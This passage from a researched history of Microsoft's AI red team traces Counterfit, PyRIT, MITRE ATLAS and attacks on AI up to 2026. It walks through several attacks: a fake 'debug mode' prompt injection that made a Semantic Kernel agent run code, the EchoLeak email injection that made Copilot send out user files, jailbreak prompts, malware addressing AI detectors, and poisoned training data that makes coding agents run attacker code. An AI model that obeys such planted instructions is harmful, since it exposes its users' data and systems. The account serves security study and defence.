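The podcast's host, Nic Fillingham, asked Pearce how he would stop criminals from using Counterfit. "I don't have a good answer for you", Pearce replied, but he argued that "offense drives defense". He said attackers would develop these methods anyway, and if a public tool led to more attacks, organisations would have a reason to protect themselves. If it didn't, attackers were evidently not interested. He thought they mostly weren't interested yet, and that his team might be ahead of schedule or "might've missed the mark completely".

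This defence is weaker than it sounds, because if attackers weren't interested, making the attacks easier could have given them a reason to start. It also doesn't help the first victims that their losses will encourage others to improve their security. Counterfit itself did not fix anything. When Fillingham asked how it helped to prevent model stealing, Pearce laughed and said that it didn't.

The better argument for releasing the tool is that its algorithms were already public, so a skilled attacker gained little except convenience. Pearce advertised it to security people by saying that the maths was already done for them. That would have helped unskilled attackers more, but it also helped every defender who had been put off by the maths.

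Anderson said the risk was everywhere, but the threat existed only in a few areas. People were already getting past models that moderated content or detected fraud by guessing, often without knowing that a model was involved. Criminals had not caught up because they had no reason to use a sophisticated algorithm while guessing worked. He expected that algorithms would take less effort than guessing as defences improved, but he did not know whether this would take one year or five.

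Others on the team sounded more alarmed. In January 2021, Siva Kumar cited a forecast, which he attributed to the research firm Gartner, that 30% of cyberattacks in 2022 would involve attacks on machine learning. Pearce sounded more urgent by November, when he and Severi warned in the abstract for their talk that people were already suffering the consequences of insecure AI. But the abstract's examples were attacks by researchers and red teams, and harms that don't require an attacker, such as mistaken identifications by the police and unfair mortgage refusals. None of them shows that criminals had started using the methods in Counterfit.

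### The evasion competition and the 2021 framework

Microsoft also gave outsiders a chance to practise through an annual contest that Anderson and Zoltan Balazs had been running. Participants had to alter finished files of real malware, without access to the original code, so that machine learning detectors would miss them. According to Microsoft, the 2021 contest drew twice as many participants as the year before.

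In December 2021, Microsoft published a framework for assessing the security of AI systems. It covers the whole life of a system, from collecting data to deploying the model, and lists threats and recommended protections at each stage. It also deals with suppliers, backups and recovery. An organisation can compare its own practices with these recommendations and track its progress in closing any gaps.

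Microsoft's reasoning is close to Pearce's, although the company did not say what part he played. It wrote that security staff were already overwhelmed, so it had adapted existing practices instead of inventing a new process. It also warned that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". Yet in the same announcement it quoted Gartner's view that AI creates security needs that "conventional controls do not address". These positions can be compatible, as the case of memorised personal data shows.

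## What lasted and what was replaced, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft's red team got access to OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 before ChatGPT became public in late 2022. Siva Kumar wrote in his SC Media column that the team's tools, taxonomy and processes suddenly did not work, and that "we had to start all over again".

The tools failed because chatbot output is harder to check automatically. Pearce built Counterfit for models that return a label or a score, so a program can check whether an attack on a receipt reader, for example, has worked. A chatbot returns paragraphs, and deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgement.

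But "all over again" overstates the change. In January 2025 the team published eight lessons from the more than 80 operations it had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. Much of the advice could have come from Pearce in 2021. The team advised red teams to attack the whole system, not only the model, and to expect ordinary security flaws. It also warned that simple tricks often work better than gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal workings to calculate the most effective change to an input.

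### New harms and new attackers

The early team looked for ways to deceive, copy or break into a system. The biggest change came with chatbots, when harmful answers also counted as failures, even if nobody had broken in. Siva Kumar's examples include instructions for making botulinum toxin into an aerosol and bad medical advice given to a person in distress.

The attackers changed too. Siva Kumar had once pictured hackers and hostile states, and now added "kids with a creative potty mouth" and malicious adults with little technical skill. Some users mean no harm, such as someone who turns to a chatbot after a pet dies.

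Security specialists could not judge all of this alone. According to Ray, Siva Kumar's group joined researchers led by Forough Poursabzi, who had been studying the harm generative models could do, intended or not. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Microsoft says dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for new kinds of risk before it released its Bing chatbot.

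In 2024 the team released PyRIT, an open-source framework for red teaming generative AI. By then the team was also using language models to attack other language models, which let it try far more prompts than people could write. Siva Kumar still thought people were essential for assessing dangerous capabilities, bias and whether an answer would make someone uncomfortable. Together, the team's members spoke 17 languages, because a model that behaves well in English may not in Telugu.

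### Old flaws in new systems

Siva Kumar's team searched Reddit, Discord, 4chan and other forums for jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers had shown that an algorithm could find strings of characters that bypassed these safeguards when added to a request. The team found none of these strings on the forums, where people shared prompts in plain language, such as the popular "Do Anything Now". This is decent evidence about casual users but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who have little reason to post their best methods on Reddit.

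The advice to attack the whole system goes back to the team's early operations. In one, the red team examined a Microsoft cloud service that used machine learning to help deploy virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. Malicious requests could get virtual machines placed where they slowed other customers' work. The team proved this on an offline copy to avoid harming real customers. Siva Kumar recalled in 2023 that such findings ended doubts inside Microsoft about whether an AI red team was useful.

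This approach matters even more for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. A case from May 2026 in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue involves Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building them. Researchers from Microsoft Defender, a separate security group, attacked a hotel-search agent:

1. They sent it a message that claimed debug mode was on and told it to search for a city using an exact string of text.
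2. The agent passed the string to its search tool.
3. The tool ran part of the search request as program code.
4. The code opened the computer's calculator, a harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run something worse.

Running untrusted text as code is an old mistake in software, and here the model only passed the text along. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number. In 2020, Siva Kumar and his co-authors complained that machine learning had no routine for tracking flaws. It now has a partial one, which works best when the flaw is in the code around a model.

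Pearce's advice to treat a model as an information asset has also held up well. Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70% let outsiders change the contents as well as read them. The registries held over 1,000 different AI models, which an attacker could have copied or altered without knowing any machine learning. An inventory and proper permissions would have prevented this exposure.

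### Counterfit and its successors

Counterfit is dormant. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to its code to 4 October 2023. In March 2025 the project had 24 unresolved issues, and Microsoft had not marked it as archived. Its GitHub page was still online in April 2026 and offered version 1.1.0. The tool's sample targets include models that classify film reviews, satellite images and credit fraud, but no chatbots.

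At least ten community lists of security tools include Counterfit, and one puts it under language model security, for which it is of little use. These lists are better evidence that people have heard of the tool than that they use it. Microsoft was still promoting Counterfit alongside PyRIT in July 2024, nine months after the tool's last change.

Companies still use models to filter spam and detect fraud, so there is still a need for Counterfit, but Microsoft shifted its attention to products that Counterfit could not test. Counterfit's successors keep Pearce's basic idea that a tester should not have to write a new script for every attack.

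In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a PyRIT-based tool for testing agents. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) explains that PyRIT is mainly for security researchers probing a finished system from outside, while RAMPART is for engineers. Microsoft said that AI safety had to become "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint". This is close to the automatic testing that Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for in 2020.

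### Microsoft's team in 2026

The team now covers far more than Pearce's did. Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* describes work on everything from single product features to frontier models. That work addresses chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as well as loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

In July 2026, the team launched the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and expertise the work requires. The company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists to join its operations. One lab, at New York University, received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). If each of the other 17 received the same amount, the total was $450,000.

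Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces a project with the US centre and its parent agency, NIST, on better ways to attack AI systems in tests. The project builds partly on the red team's research and tools.

Some people from Pearce's time are still involved. Amanda Minnich, who worked on his team, and Giorgio Severi, his co-speaker in 2021, co-wrote a November 2026 study of coding agents, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). *Trained to betray* shows how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that others train further, can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. In its 2019 guidance, Microsoft had called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. By 2026, the attack could give an outsider control of a computer as well as corrupt a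 model's answers.

### Pearce after Microsoft

Pearce had moved to NVIDIA by 2022. His NVIDIA profile describes his work there as attacking machine learning systems and using machine learning to help red teams. According to a biography from SANS, a security training organisation, he led NVIDIA's AI red team after leading Azure's. The biography also says that he sits on the steering committee of the AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacker conference, and that he helped design and host a capture the flag contest for it, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text.

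He also co-authored *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The paper argued that data poisoning, the attack organisations had told Microsoft they feared most, was feasible against the huge datasets used to train modern models.

In 2023, Pearce founded the company Dreadnode with Nick Landers, his partner in an earlier attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. OODA Loop's *Dreadnode* lists Pearce as chief executive. SecurityWeek reported that the company raised $14 million for two products, Strikes and Spyglass. In Strikes, AI agents practise hacking in realistic settings. Dreadnode also hosts a conference on offensive AI in San Diego, according to the podcast Found In The Rockies.

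Dreadnode works on testing AI systems, but Strikes has more in common with the part of Pearce and Landers's early research that used machine learning as an attacker's tool. Their decision tree for spotting sandboxes was a small example of this, and agents that hack are a far more ambitious one.

### Tracing the influence

Pearce's career is the clearest link between Microsoft's early program and the rest of the industry. He led AI red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA, then founded a company in the field. He may well have taken his methods with him, but neither NVIDIA's profile nor the SANS biography describes how NVIDIA's team worked or what it adopted from Microsoft.

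The evidence of Counterfit's influence is more specific. Microsoft reports that MITRE integrated the software into MITRE's own tools. This is good evidence that another organisation found it useful, though the report comes from the company that made Counterfit. Microsoft also worked with Hugging Face, a site where people share models, on a security scanner for AI. The scanner may have been influenced by Counterfit, but Microsoft does not say so.

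ATLAS is now much larger than the matrix Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The July 2026 edition has 16 tactics and case studies numbered from 0 to 67, and still includes the Proofpoint attack. MITRE (2026) now updates the catalogue monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity, from "feasible" (the technique has worked in research) up to "realized". This filter fits Mikel Rodriguez's original advice to start from real incidents.

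Microsoft helped start ATLAS, but others contributed to this growth. The security firm Zenity helped write the techniques for attacking agents, and many of the newer cases come from other companies and independent researchers.

Other links are only a matter of timing. Facebook had a group called an AI red team by 2019, before Pearce joined Microsoft. Tech Brew reported in 2022 that Google's testers began with a product's users and fairness concerns, then checked how the product handled characteristics such as religion, gender and sexual orientation. That is closer to what Microsoft added after 2022 than to anything Pearce's team did. There is no record here of influence in either direction between Google and Microsoft.

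### Whether attackers came

In June 2021, Pearce said attackers were not really thinking about machine learning and wondered whether his team had missed the mark. The case studies in ATLAS allow a partial check. Of the 41 most recent, 30 are exercises by researchers and 11 are real incidents. The table sorts the incidents by whether the attackers targeted a model, targeted the software and accounts around it, or merely used AI to commit another crime.

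| Incident | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals altered company logos to fool an image model | Attack on a model |
| ProKYC, 2024 | A group sold deepfakes for passing identity checks | Attack on a model |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | A group used stolen accounts and bypassed safeguards to make sexual images | Attack on a model |
| Skynet malware, 2025 | Malware contained text telling AI detectors to report it as safe | Attack on a model |
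| Claude distillation, 2026 | Three AI companies trained models on Claude's answers, according to its maker, Anthropic | Attack on a model |
| "LLMjacking", 2024 | Thieves used stolen passwords to sell access to language models | Around a model |
| Hugging Face, 2025 | Attackers hid malware in model files | Around a model |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | An intruder added instructions to delete users' files to a coding assistant | Around a model |
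| Postmark, 2025 | A fake email tool for agents secretly copied every message to its author | Around a model |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Malware used a language model to write its commands | Crime using AI |
| SesameOp, 2025 | Spies sent commands to malware through an OpenAI service | Crime using AI |

Attackers did come, and the oldest of these incidents dates from December 2022, 18 months after Pearce's interview. But several of the attacks were crude, and some failed. The altered logos fooled one model, but other parts of the same system detected the pages. Skynet's message did not work on any model the researchers tested, and a syntax error stopped the instructions in Amazon Q from running.

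None of MITRE's descriptions of the 11 incidents mentions the kind of search algorithm that Counterfit automates. This fits what Anderson said in 2021, that criminals would have no reason to use such algorithms while guessing worked. It is also mildly reassuring about the decision to release the tool, although public summaries rarely mention an attacker's software.

The Claude case is the largest and the closest to Pearce's own work. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. Pearce and Landers had copied a model to evade it, but in the Claude case the copy was the goal. The organisations that ranked model stealing above evasion in 2020 look more justified now than they did then.

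They predicted other attacks less well. Data poisoning received the most votes in that study, but none of the 11 incidents involved poisoned training data. Nobody voted for supply-chain attacks or ordinary software flaws, the categories that best fit the Hugging Face, Amazon Q and Postmark incidents. Poisoning may be more common than it appears, because it is hard to detect. ATLAS includes only cases that someone noticed, investigated and submitted, so it can't be used to measure how often attackers target AI.

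It is unclear whether organisations know more about attacks on models than they did in 2020, when few of those Microsoft interviewed knew much. The February 2026 survey by Kakkad and colleagues had 12 respondents, too few to show a trend, and recruited some of them at a 2023 conference. Only eight had experience with neural networks, and four of them saw potential security problems in the kind used for images.

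Even the survey's main result, the contrast between people with security and machine learning backgrounds, depends on the cutoff the authors chose. They counted a result as a correlation if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The figures were 1.7% and 3.5% for the two measures of security background, and 5.6% and 10.1% for the two measures of machine learning background. With 12 people, the difference between 3.5% and 5.6% means very little.

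### Security theatre and narrow testing

As AI red teaming became popular, critics warned in 2024 that it could become security theatre, testing that reassures the public without making products safer. This criticism does not fit Pearce's best-known attack, because it led to a fix that customers could apply, and anyone could compare the CVE entry with Proofpoint's reply.

The work inside Microsoft is harder to defend because outsiders see so little of it. The company has published some case studies and tools, but we can't tell from a count of 80 operations how many serious flaws the team found or how many the company fixed before release.

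Siva Kumar wrote in April 2025 that his team had tested all of Microsoft's flagship Copilot AI assistants. ATLAS dates EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot found by researchers at Aim Security, to the following month. An attacker could steal data by sending the user an email with instructions hidden in the text. When Copilot later retrieved the email to help answer a question, it would follow the instructions, search the user's files and send what it found to the attacker. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything, and the attack got past several defences, including some designed to stop hidden instructions.

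Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. One such flaw does not make a red team useless, and Siva Kumar had written in the same column that no system is foolproof. But the public can't tell whether the red team missed the flaw, found it and failed to get it fixed, or never had time to look, and each would call for a different remedy. Independent labs could help, and Microsoft's gifts leave them free to choose their own research but do not give them access to the red team's reports.

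Another criticism, from 2025, is that AI red teams focus on models and neglect the systems around them. This hardly applies to Pearce's team, which treated the model as a small part of the target. Its blind spot was harm that occurs without an attacker, such as a loan model treating applicants unfairly. A team that starts by asking what an attacker wants may never test for that, and Counterfit's attacks were not designed to find it.
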